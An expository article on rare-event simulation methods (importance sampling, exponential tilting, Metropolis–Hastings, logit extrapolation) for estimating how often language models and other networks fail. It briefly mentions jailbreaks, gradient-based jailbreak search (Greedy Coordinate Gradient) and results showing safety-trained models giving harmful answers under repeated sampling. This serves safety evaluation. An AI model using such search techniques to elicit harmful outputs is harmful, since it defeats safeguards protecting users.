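# Rare-event simulation methods for estimating how often neural networks fail

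## Rare failures and the cost of counting them

Rare-event simulation is a branch of statistics for estimating probabilities too small to measure by running a system and counting its failures. Engineers use it for bridges, nuclear reactors and communication networks, where a tolerable failure rate may be one in a million or lower and observing failures directly would take too many trials. Researchers applied it to image classifiers in the late 2010s. Most of the work on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, dates from 2025 and 2026. The *target model* is the network whose failure probability we want to estimate.

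Even rare failures happen often when a model handles enough queries. OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT users sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a response that occurs once per million messages occurs about 2,500 times a day, a calculation that *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses as motivation. The traffic has probably grown since, because OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gives more than a billion weekly users, roughly double the number at the time of the message count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a much smaller service, in which a model answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. That model fails once a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one failure on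 any given day and a less than 0.1% chance of a week without any.

A model's failure rate can also rise without any change to the model. Suppose a certain odd phrasing makes a model fail every time, and one message in a million contains it. If somebody posts the phrasing online and one message in a thousand soon contains it, the failure rate rises a thousandfold. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give this kind of shift between training and deployment as a main reason to care about events that never turn up in testing, and they point to "jailbreaks", prompts that people write to get around a model's safety training. The same shift limits the usefulness of an estimate. The Alignment Research Center cautions in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that a figure for one fixed set of inputs may reveal very little about how often a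 system fails in practice.

### What the probability is a probability of

Wu and Hilton write the quantity as

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

Here M is the target model and D is the *reference distribution*, the stated distribution of inputs over which the probability is defined. C is the *judge*, a program or another model that maps the output to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The *rare event* is the set of cases on which the judge returns 1. In the Alignment Research Center's illustration, x is a description of an engineering project, M(x) is the action that an AI assistant suggests for it, and C is a detector for actions that would cause large-scale harm. Because p depends on both D and C, the question "how often does this model fail?" has no answer until both are specified.

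The randomness in the formula can come from two places. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, it comes from the input. Their small language models always return the most probable next *token* (a word or a fragment of one), so the same input always gives the same answer. The experiments draw each input's tokens independently from a fixed distribution, such as one over hexadecimal characters, or one over capital letters and punctuation that follow "She screamed:". The probability is the share of such inputs on which the model returns one particular token.

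Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead hold the prompt fixed and let the output vary. Chatbots normally pick each token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can get many different answers. The reference distribution is the distribution of these answers, and the failure probability is the chance that an answer drawn from it is a failure. Angell and colleagues set up the problem in the same way, as does *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026).

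A result about random inputs can't replace one about random outputs, or vice versa. Two models could each fail on one message in a million overall, but in different ways. Model A fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on any other, while Model B fails one time in a million on every prompt. Counting failures in ordinary traffic, with one answer per prompt, would not distinguish them. But anyone who finds A's bad prompt can produce the failure at will, and B has no such prompt. A million answers to one ordinary prompt would yield about one failure from B and almost certainly none from A. A test that checks only the most probable answer to each prompt would miss B's failures, however many prompts it covered.

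Whether a real model fails can depend on both the prompt and the random sampling of its response. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When they took only the most probable response, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The shares from repeated sampling may be too high, because another language model judged the responses. Even if every response were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one response for about 63% of requests. The researchers also found that rewording a request, with no attempt at a jailbreak, could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt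 may be badly wrong for a paraphrase of it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate approach in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" is engineers' shorthand for 99.999% reliability). They randomly vary the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, have the model solve each version several times, and take the majority answer. Voting removes much of the randomness in the outputs, so the remaining failures are mostly on problems that the model gets wrong consistently.

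### How a language model assigns a probability to a response

Given the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response x₁, x₂, …, x_T to a prompt c is therefore a product:

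p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the response has probability 0.001. The reference distribution also includes the sampling settings. The main one is the *temperature*, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each token is drawn. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the output for a given input is no longer random.

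Anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a given response, and importance sampling depends on this. The probability of failure is much harder to calculate because it is the sum of the probabilities of every response that the judge would flag. GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Yang and colleagues put the number of possible ten-token responses at about 10⁴⁷. That is too many to add up, so the probability of failure has to be estimated by sampling.

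### The cost of direct sampling

*Direct sampling*, or naive Monte Carlo, means drawing n times from the reference distribution and dividing the number of failures by n. Each draw is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability p, and one such toss has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent tosses add, so the number of failures has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The *relative error* is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability:

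relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, and 1% requires about 10,000.

For p = 10⁻⁵ and a relative error of 10%, the formula gives n = 1/(10⁻⁵ × 0.1²), or ten million runs. Kim and colleagues get the same number by requiring a standard error of 10⁻⁶. Liu and colleagues suggest on the order of a million runs for an event this rare, which would produce only about ten failures and a relative error of 32%. That is enough to estimate the order of magnitude, but too rough to show that one model fails a quarter less often than another.

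Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, through models of one, two and four layers so that they could check their methods against measured probabilities. These models are tiny by current standards. The events they studied had measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "ground truth" for the rarest events has a relative error near 50%. Few evaluators could afford a check on that scale for a large model that writes hundreds of tokens per response and needs a judge to read each response.

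Far fewer than 1/p runs will usually produce no failures. As Wu and Hilton note, an estimate of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, but a set of runs without failures does put an upper limit on p. The chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or very nearly 3/n. After n runs without a failure, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n, because any larger p would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time.

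Ten thousand responses without a failure set an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate at that limit would produce 750,000 failures daily. The limit holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples, and only for failures the judge can recognize.

| True probability p | Runs for one expected failure | Clean runs to put the 3/n limit at p | Runs for 10% relative error |
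|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

### Comparing a method with direct sampling

An estimator is *unbiased* if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true probability. Direct sampling is unbiased, and so is importance sampling when its proposal can produce every failure that the target model can. But an unbiased estimator can still be far from the truth in every single experiment. If an event has p = 10⁻⁹ and the budget is a million runs, direct sampling gives an estimate of zero in about 999 experiments out of 1,000. In the remaining one, the estimate is usually 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high. An unbiased estimator is useful only if its *variance*, the average squared distance between the estimate and its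 mean, is low enough. The relative error expresses that variance on a scale suited to small probabilities.

A method's *gain* is the number of samples that direct sampling needs divided by the number that the method needs for the same accuracy. If direct sampling needs ten million runs and another method needs ten thousand, the gain is 1,000. But many methods require training or tuning first. If that takes as much computation as another 990,000 runs, the gain falls to 10, unless the computation can be spread across many estimates.

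Published gains are therefore hard to compare. Angell and colleagues report that they match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for harmful answers with probabilities around 10⁻⁴. That figure counts only the responses drawn for each request, not the tuning they did beforehand on a tenth of the requests. Yang and colleagues report an average gain of more than 800, with training included, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. The larger gain does not show that their method is better, because direct sampling needs between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as many runs at those probabilities as at 10⁻⁴. A method that needed the same computation at every probability would show a larger gain on rarer events. The two papers also measure accuracy differently. Yang and colleagues use the number of orders of magnitude by which an estimate is off in 95% of repeated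 runs, because occasional huge errors dominate the variance and a limited set of repetitions can easily miss them.

Four families of methods are designed to reach a given accuracy with fewer runs. Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution, the *proposal*, in which failures are common, then multiplies each failure by an *importance weight* (its probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the proposal) to correct for the change. Splitting gives each input or partial response a *score* for how close it has come to failure, copies the promising ones as they pass a series of *levels*, and corrects for the copying so that the final estimate is still a probability under the reference distribution. The cross-entropy method builds a proposal in rounds, refitting it each time to the samples that failed or came closest to failing. Control variates pair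 a measurement that takes a lot of work with an easier one that tends to err in the same direction and whose true average the evaluator knows or can easily estimate. The evaluator then uses the error in the easier measurement to correct the harder one. The families overlap in practice. For example, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling for the estimate and a version of the cross-entropy method to choose the proposal.

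## Importance sampling and what decides its variance

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces importance sampling to nuclear-shielding calculations of around 1950, in which very few simulated particles got through the shield. Write f(x) for the probability of a sample x under the reference distribution and g(x) for its probability under the proposal, where x can be an input or a whole response. With n samples from the proposal, the estimate is the sum of the failures' importance weights divided by n:

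p̂ = (1/n) × Σᵢ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with w(x) = f(x)/g(x).

Here I(x) is 1 if x belongs to the rare event and 0 otherwise. A failure that is a thousand times likelier under the proposal than under the reference distribution counts as a thousandth of a failure each time it turns up. The average value of one term is

Σₓ g(x) × I(x) f(x)/g(x) = Σₓ I(x) f(x) = p,

so the estimator is unbiased. (For continuous quantities, f and g are densities and the sums are integrals.) The cancellation of g(x) works only where g(x) is above zero. If the proposal leaves some failures out, the estimate settles on the probability of the rest, however many samples the evaluator draws. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, suggests a "safe harbour": use a proposal that can produce everything the reference distribution can.

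One proposal has no error at all. It is the reference distribution conditioned on the event,

g*(x) = I(x) f(x)/p,

which produces only failures and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged. Every sample then has weight f(x)/g*(x) = p, and a single draw gives the exact answer. But the formula for g* contains p, so anyone able to write it down has no need to simulate. A process that unfolds in steps has the same difficulty at every step. L’Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, describe the perfect proposal for such a process: multiply the probability of each step by the chance of eventual failure after the step, divided by the chance before it. That requires the failure probability from every intermediate state. A good approximation to those probabilities can still bring a large gain, and much of the classical work consists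 of finding one.

### Event scarcity and weight dispersion

How far a practical proposal falls short of g* depends on two quantities. Let r be the chance that a sample from the proposal is a failure, and let g_E be the proposal conditioned on the event. Inside the event, f = p g* and g = r g_E, so each weight equals (p/r) × g*/g_E. Squaring the weights, averaging them over the proposal and subtracting p² gives the decomposition that Yang and colleagues use to design their method:

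Var(p̂) = (p²/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

The term χ² (the chi-square divergence) is the average of (g*/g_E − 1)² over failures drawn from the proposal. It is zero when the proposal keeps the relative probabilities of the failures, and it grows when the proposal makes some failures much more likely and others only slightly more likely or less likely. Yang and colleagues call (1 − r)/r *event scarcity* and χ²/r *weight dispersion*. The number of samples needed for a relative error of 10% is 100 times the sum in the square brackets.

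Direct sampling uses the reference distribution as its proposal, so r = p, there is no weight dispersion, and the scarcity term alone gives the formula from the previous section. The scarcity term falls quickly as r rises. It is down to 1 once half the samples are failures, and it can't fall below zero. Weight dispersion has no upper limit, so a proposal can produce a failure almost every time and still give a very poor estimate of p.

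### A worked example: five standard deviations

Suppose X has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rare event is X > 5. Its probability is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. A natural proposal is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of θ. The weight is

w(x) = exp(θ²/2 − θx).

With θ = 5, a sample at the threshold has weight e^(−12.5), or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and a sample at 6 has weight 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The variance depends on the average squared weight of the failures. One factor of w turns the proposal's density back into the reference density, and completing the square in the exponent deals with the other:

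average of I(x) w(x)² = e^(θ²) × Pr(X > 5 + θ).

For θ = 5, the second moment is e²⁵ × 7.62 × 10⁻²⁴, or 5.49 × 10⁻¹³. Dividing by p² gives 6.68, and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.68 per sample. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 570 samples. Direct sampling takes about 3.5 × 10⁸, roughly 610,000 times as many. The proposal needed no training because the evaluator knew where to put it.

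The same formula gives the result for other means:

| Mean of the proposal | Samples that are failures | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct sampling) | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million | 0 | 350 million |
| 3 | 2.3% | 43 | 17 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 4.7 | 570 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 463 | 46,000 |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | almost 0 | 1.2 million | 120 million |

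Even when the proposal has mean 5, most of the estimator's variance comes from weight dispersion. A standard normal variable that exceeds 5 has an average value of 5.19, while failures drawn from the proposal average 5.80. The mismatch is severe when the proposal has mean 10, because about 93% of the event's probability lies between 5 and 5.5, where the proposal puts only about three samples per million.

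A thousand samples from the mean-10 proposal would almost certainly all be failures, and the smallest would typically be near 6.8. The estimate would be around 10⁻¹¹, more than ten thousand times too small. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyze this kind of error for sums of many independent terms. They show that with too few samples for the proposal, the estimate is either zero or close to the probability of a smaller event inside the true one. Here the thousand samples in effect estimate the probability of exceeding 6.8.

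Choi and Glynn also find that getting past this stage takes roughly e^D samples, where D is the relative entropy, the average of ln(g*/g) over samples from g*. For the single normal variable, D is 1.6 with the mean-5 proposal and 13.2 with the mean-10 proposal. As a rough guide, it therefore takes about five samples in the first case and 540,000 in the second before the estimate is likely to have the right order of magnitude.

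### Exponential tilting

Shifting the mean of a normal distribution is a special case of *exponential tilting*, which Hesterberg calls the most common way to design a proposal. Given a score s(x) that is higher for samples nearer to failure, the tilted distribution is

g_θ(x) = f(x) e^(θ s(x)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ), the average of e^(θ s(x)) under the reference distribution, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight is Z(θ) e^(−θ s(x)). It depends on x only through the score, so two failures with the same score always have the same weight. If the event is "score above t", no failure can weigh more than one exactly at the threshold. A common rule is to choose θ so that the average score under the proposal equals t, which for the normal example means a mean of 5. (The best mean is about 5.1, with almost no difference in the result.)

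The tilt can also simplify weights that would otherwise depend on a whole history. In *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, Siegmund (1976) considered a test that adds up evidence until the total leaves an interval, and asked how often the total leaves at the top when it drifts downward on average. In general, the weight depends on both the final total and the number of steps taken. Siegmund chose a tilt that makes the weight depend only on the final total, and proved this tilt optimal in the limit as the upper boundary moves away. For normally distributed steps, this tilt reverses the drift. If the original total falls by 0.1 per step on average, the simulated total rises by 0.1 per step on average.

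Theorists judge a proposal by how its relative error behaves as the event gets rarer. An estimator has *bounded relative error* if the relative error of one sample stays below a fixed limit as p goes to zero, so the same number of samples is enough for a given accuracy at any rarity. Direct sampling lacks this property, but the shifted normal comes close. For a threshold t and a proposal with mean t, the relative variance grows roughly linearly with t, while p shrinks about as fast as e^(−t²/2). At t = 10, the event has probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, and about 1,200 samples still give 10% relative error.

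This weaker property, *logarithmic efficiency*, means that the average squared weight of the failures shrinks at the same exponential rate as p², though their ratio may still grow slowly. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider the chance that the average of many independent terms exceeds a threshold, when large values of each term are at least exponentially rare. They show that tilting every term by the same amount is logarithmically efficient for exactly one value of θ, the one that makes the expected average equal the threshold. Even that value doesn't give bounded relative error, because of the overshoot seen in the table above, and the number of samples has to grow with the square root of the number of terms. For normally distributed terms, they show that adjusting the tilt after each term, according to the distance left to the threshold, keeps the overshoot small and gives bounded relative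 error.

### Checking the weights

Outside such textbook cases, nobody can calculate the dispersion term exactly, because it compares the proposal with g*. Evaluators look at the weights they have drawn. The *effective sample size*,

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. It is the number of equally weighted samples whose average would have the same variance, but the derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers. Owen points out that they are in fact linked to the quantity that the evaluator is averaging.

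Because of that link, it matters which weights go into the formula when the event is rare. In the normal example with θ = 5, 570 samples contain about 285 failures, which are worth about 85 equally weighted ones. If the evaluator also includes the non-failures, nₑ typically falls to one or two, because a sample near 2 weighs about three million times as much as one just above 5. The low nₑ does not indicate a poor estimate here, because non-failures add nothing to the estimate, whatever their weight.

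In an example from Owen's lectures, a low effective sample size correctly indicated a poor proposal. A software project has ten tasks of random length and takes about 18 days on average, and the aim is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70. Direct sampling found two such projects in 10,000. Owen first tried a proposal that made all ten tasks four times as long on average. This gave an effective sample size of 4.9 out of 10,000, with one sample carrying 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain in which any delay holds up the whole project, worked much better. With 200,000 samples, it gave an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with direct sampling. The estimate from direct sampling had been about six times too high.

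A high effective sample size is much less informative than a low one. Choi and Glynn describe proposals that produce many failures with moderate weights, so the sample variance is low even though no sample has yet come from the most likely part of the event. The variance is also harder to estimate than the probability. L'Ecuyer and colleagues note that a reliable estimate of the variance depends on higher powers of the weights, which rare large weights affect even more.

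### Mixing in the reference distribution

Hesterberg's remedy for extreme weights is a *defensive mixture*. The evaluator takes a fraction λ of the samples from the reference distribution and the rest from a designed proposal g₀, and computes every weight from the combined density:

w(x) = f(x) / [λ f(x) + (1 − λ) g₀(x)] ≤ 1/λ.

With λ = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10. Owen gives the corresponding upper bound on the variance, which for a rare event is about 1/λ times the variance of direct sampling. Hesterberg generally uses λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

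This protection requires few extra samples when g₀ is good. In the five-standard-deviation example, λ = 0.1 raises the requirement from 570 samples to about 640, and λ = 0.5 raises it to about 1,200. The mixture can also improve other estimates from the same run. Hesterberg used a shifted normal to estimate the 1% chance that a standard normal variable X exceeds 2.326. Compared with direct sampling, this reduced the variance of that estimate by a factor of 37, but it increased the variance of the average of X, computed from the same samples, by a factor of 1,433. A mixture with λ = 0.5 brought the error in the average close to the level of direct sampling and still estimated the 1% probability with about a nineteenth of direct sampling's squared error.

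For very rare events the guarantee is weak, because it only limits how much worse than direct sampling the result can be. A perfect weight in the normal example is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so a weight of 10 is 35 million times too large. Even a much lower limit on the weights can still leave the estimate inefficient. The mean-10 proposal needs 120 million samples, although none of its failures has a weight above 1 even without a mixture.

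### What the classical theory assumes

The normal example worked because the evaluator could compute both densities exactly. Without the constant Z(θ), the weights of a tilted distribution are known only up to a common factor. Dividing the estimate by the average of all the weights cancels that factor. On the 1% normal tail, however, with 40 samples from the shifted proposal, Hesterberg found that this division raised the mean squared error about sixtyfold and left it worse than direct sampling. Even the best proposal for this estimator puts half its samples outside the event, and Owen's lower bound on the estimator's variance implies at least 400 samples for 10% relative error. Tilting a language model's responses by a score raises the same problem, since Z(θ) is then an average over every possible response. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* handles it by sampling at several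 values of θ and solving for all the constants together.

The evaluator also knew that the event consisted of all values above 5. If values below −5 counted as failures too, the mean-5 proposal would give half the true probability in practically every experiment, and the weights would look no worse. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases where a tilt chosen by the standard theory does worse than direct sampling, sometimes with infinite variance. In all of them the event can happen in more than one way, and sampling under the tilt rarely produces the less likely ways.

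If we can list the ways a rare event can happen, we can give each its own proposal distribution. Hesterberg did this for an electricity company that wanted to know how often it would run out of oil in winter, an event with a probability of about 0.003. In a simplified model of three winter months, an equal mixture of the reference distribution and one tilted version of it was about 12 times as efficient as direct sampling. Replacing the single tilted distribution with seven, one for each combination of months that could cause a shortage, made the method 55 times as efficient as direct sampling.

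Finally, the classical proposals have few settings. The normal example had one, and Owen's project had ten task lengths, of which four mattered. A proposal for a language model has to change the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens at every step, depending on all the text so far. Yang and colleagues note that even modest mismatches at single steps multiply over a long response.

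## Importance sampling over a network's inputs

An evaluator can't know in advance which inputs bring a large neural network close to failure, so the proposal has to be learned from the network's behavior. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this for two simulated agents: a car on randomly generated tracks, and a humanoid that starts in a random standing posture and has to stay upright. A typical fully trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train a second network to predict its falls. The agents had failed far more often earlier in training, so the researchers trained the predictor on those episodes. If h(x) is the predicted chance of failure from starting condition x, and luck during the episode also affects the outcome, the proposal with the lowest variance is proportional to f(x)√h(x), where f is the reference distribution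 as before, so if two starts are equally likely under f and one fails four times as often, it gets only twice as many tests.

For the car, the method needed 750 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. These counts exclude the data used to train the predictor, which was reused from the agents' own training. The true probabilities came from 5 million and 20 million episodes of direct sampling. Finding a single fall took a median of 33 episodes, far fewer than estimating how often falls happen. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure, so if the predictor rates one kind as too unlikely, the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues also had to assume that a finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of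 weaker ones.

### Thousands of rare outputs with measured probabilities

Wu and Hilton had no weaker versions of their models to learn from, so they used gradients instead. Their target models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two or four layers. For each input, a model computes a *logit* for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary and outputs the token with the largest logit. The rare event is that the model outputs one particular token, chosen beforehand.

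An input is a string of 21 to 34 tokens, x = (x₁, …, x_k). Each position i has its own distribution fᵢ, and the positions are independent, so f(x) is the product of the fᵢ(xᵢ). The eight reference distributions include the hexadecimal strings, the screamed capitals, strings of Python tokens that always end in a colon, Spanish words in random order, and a template of the form "A for American R for Return" in which the initials are fixed and the words are random. The researchers developed their methods on four of the distributions, then tested the final methods on the other four. The results were similar on both sets of four.

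For each model and distribution, 256 tokens were picked at random from those with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, for a total of 6,144 probabilities. A token had to be the model's output in at least five of the 2³² direct runs to be included. Some of the rarest tokens met this cutoff only because they happened to appear more often than expected, so the recorded probabilities for the rarest tokens are probably slightly too high.

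Each method was then allowed 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. In that many runs, direct sampling would produce, on average, 0.66 wins for a token at the top of the range and 0.00007 for one at the bottom.

### Tilting each token separately

The first method is independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS). Picture the input as a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 where a token is present and 0 everywhere else. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the chosen token's logit with respect to every entry in the table. The entry for position i and token v is a linear guess at how the logit would change if v stood at position i, up to a constant shared by all tokens at that position. The average of this entry over many inputs is the score sᵢ(v), and the proposal is

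gᵢ(v) ∝ fᵢ(v) exp(sᵢ(v)/T).

This is exponential tilting applied one position at a time, with 1/T in place of θ. The temperature T is separate from the one used to sample the model's output. Because the positions stay independent, each normalizing constant is a single sum over the vocabulary, and the importance weight is exactly the product of the ratios fᵢ(xᵢ)/gᵢ(xᵢ).

Suppose a token has a 1% chance of appearing at some position, its score is 2 higher than that of every other token there, and T is 0.5. The tilt multiplies its odds by e⁴, about 55, which raises its chance to 36%. Each time it appears, it contributes a factor of 0.028 to the weight. If such a token appears at three positions, the factors multiply to about 0.00002.

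The scores should describe the inputs that the proposal produces, but the proposal depends on the scores. Wu and Hilton therefore update both in rounds. All scores start at zero, so the first batch comes from the reference distribution. They add the gradients from each batch to a running average in which each round counts 0.9 times as much as the next. This average gives the new scores, which define the next proposal. They also estimate p from each batch, using the weights for the proposal that generated it, and average these estimates to get the final answer. The answer is unbiased because no batch influences its own proposal.

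The method's weakness is that it treats each token's effect as linear and separate. Suppose the network outputs the chosen token only when the last two input tokens are identical. Every choice for the last token then looks equally good when averaged over the second-to-last token, so the scores don't help. A proposal that samples each position independently could make matches common only by favoring one token in both positions, which would undersample all the other matching pairs.

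### A random walk through the inputs

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) scores the input as a whole, with the logit M_t(x) of the chosen token t:

g(x) = f(x) exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z.

This proposal can favor combinations of tokens. It is also impossible to draw from directly, because Z is a sum over every possible input. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm gets around the problem with a random walk that uses only ratios of g, from which Z cancels. In the long run the walk visits each input as often as g requires. One step goes as follows:

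1. Pick a position i at random.
2. Compute the gradient of M_t with respect to the token at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to fᵢ(v) exp(gradient for v / T).
4. Run the model on the edited input x′ and compute r = g(x′)φ(x | x′) / [g(x)φ(x′ | x)], where φ(x′ | x) is the chance of suggesting x′ from x.
5. Move to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. Otherwise stay at x.

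The method proposes edits using a technique from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that other researchers built to write jailbreaks. An attacker can keep any edit that raises the logit, but estimating a probability requires visiting inputs in known proportions, so the φ terms in r correct for the bias that the gradient introduces into the proposals. After a burn-in period, which reduces the influence of the starting input, the method records the current input at every step.

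The weight of a recorded input is Z exp(−M_t(x)/T), so the estimate still needs Z. The average of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over the proposal is exactly 1/Z, and the walk's own samples can supply it. Substituting gives

p̂ = Σⱼ I(xⱼ) exp(−M_t(xⱼ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−M_t(xⱼ)/T).

This is the same division by the average weight that did badly in Hesterberg's normal-tail example. The denominator depends mostly on inputs with low logits, which the walk seldom visits, and a walk that misses them will overestimate p. However, Wu (2025) reports in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* that how Z was handled mattered little in practice because most of the error came from other steps. One obvious source of that error is that consecutive inputs differ by at most one token, so a thousand steps carry much less information than a thousand independent draws.

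### Why the search often returns zero

If none of the sampled inputs causes a failure, the importance-sampling estimate is exactly zero, no matter how close any of them came to causing one. This happened often in Wu and Hilton's experiments, even with the altered proposals.

Part of the problem is that text is discrete. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a token can only be replaced whole, and the linear approximation can be badly wrong for a change that large. The score is also only a proxy for the event. An edit that raises the chosen token's logit does not make that token the most likely one if it raises a competitor's logit even more.

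Another difficulty is that the random walk changes one token at a time. Suppose the chosen output token has the highest logit only when two particular input tokens appear together, and either of them alone lowers that logit by 5. With T = 1, the drop multiplies r for the first edit by e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, and the gradient-guided proposals may never include that edit. Lowering T makes the walk favor high logits more strongly, but also makes it more likely to stay near the first high-logit inputs it finds. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between producing the rare output often and covering all the inputs that cause it.

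### Extrapolating from internal activations

The other two methods in the study draw samples only from the reference distribution and can give a positive estimate even when the chosen token wins on none of the samples. *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) works on the vector of 512 numbers that the model computes just before the logits. The logits are a linear function of this vector, so the vectors for which the chosen token wins form a convex region with flat sides, one for each competing token.

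QLD runs the model on n random inputs, collects the n vectors, and changes coordinates so that the components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. It then finds the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the model output the chosen token, and splits each sampled vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b. QLD treats a and b as independent, so it can pair every a with every b to get n² combinations from n samples. Its estimate is the fraction of these combinations that would make the model output the chosen token.

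With n near 2¹⁶ there are about 2³² combinations, as many as the real runs behind the ground truth. Because the region is convex, the values of a that work with a given b form a single interval, so the method can sort the a's once and look up how many lie in each interval instead of checking every combination. The running time grows only slightly faster than n, and most of it is spent running the model.

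QLD assumes that a and b are independent, but the change of coordinates guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. QLD will underestimate the chosen token's probability if extreme values of a tend to come with remainders that help that token, and overestimate it if those remainders tend to favor its competitors. The method grew out of an attempt to fit a normal distribution to the logits. Hilton recalls that the bulk of the data was a poor guide to the tails, and that the split into two parts was what helped. Wu also tried fitting a normal distribution to one of the parts, which avoided estimates of zero but performed worse.

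*Gaussian logit difference* (GLD) is a simple baseline. For each random input, it records the chosen token's logit minus the largest logit. It then fits a normal distribution to these differences and bases its estimate on the area above zero. The fit is necessarily crude, because the real difference is zero when the chosen token has the largest logit and negative otherwise.

### Scoring the estimates

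To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

Only the ratio matters, so an error at 10⁻⁹ counts as much as the same relative error at 10⁻⁵. Underestimates cost much more than overestimates:

| Estimate divided by truth | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 94.4 |
| 1/10 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 |

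The loss is asymmetric so that someone who is unsure of p minimizes the expected loss by reporting the average of the values p might take, which makes it a *proper scoring rule*. Squared error on a logarithmic scale penalizes over- and underestimates equally, but its expected value is smallest when the logarithm of the reported value equals the average of log p, which can be far below the logarithm of the average p.

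An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so the researchers corrected every estimate using p̂ → a p̂^c + b, with separate constants for each method and distribution. GLD has its own formula with fitted constants. They chose the constants to minimize the loss against the measured probabilities, and scored each token with constants fitted to the other 255.

This correction makes the results harder to interpret. A method whose raw estimates were always a hundred times too low would score very well, because setting a = 100 corrects them. Direct sampling returns zero for almost every token at this budget, so the correction turns it into the best constant guess for each distribution, which the study uses as its baseline. An evaluator with a new model would have no measured probabilities to fit, and so would have to use the raw estimates. The losses therefore measure how much information each method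 provides about which outputs are rarer than others, but they can't be converted into a gain over direct sampling.

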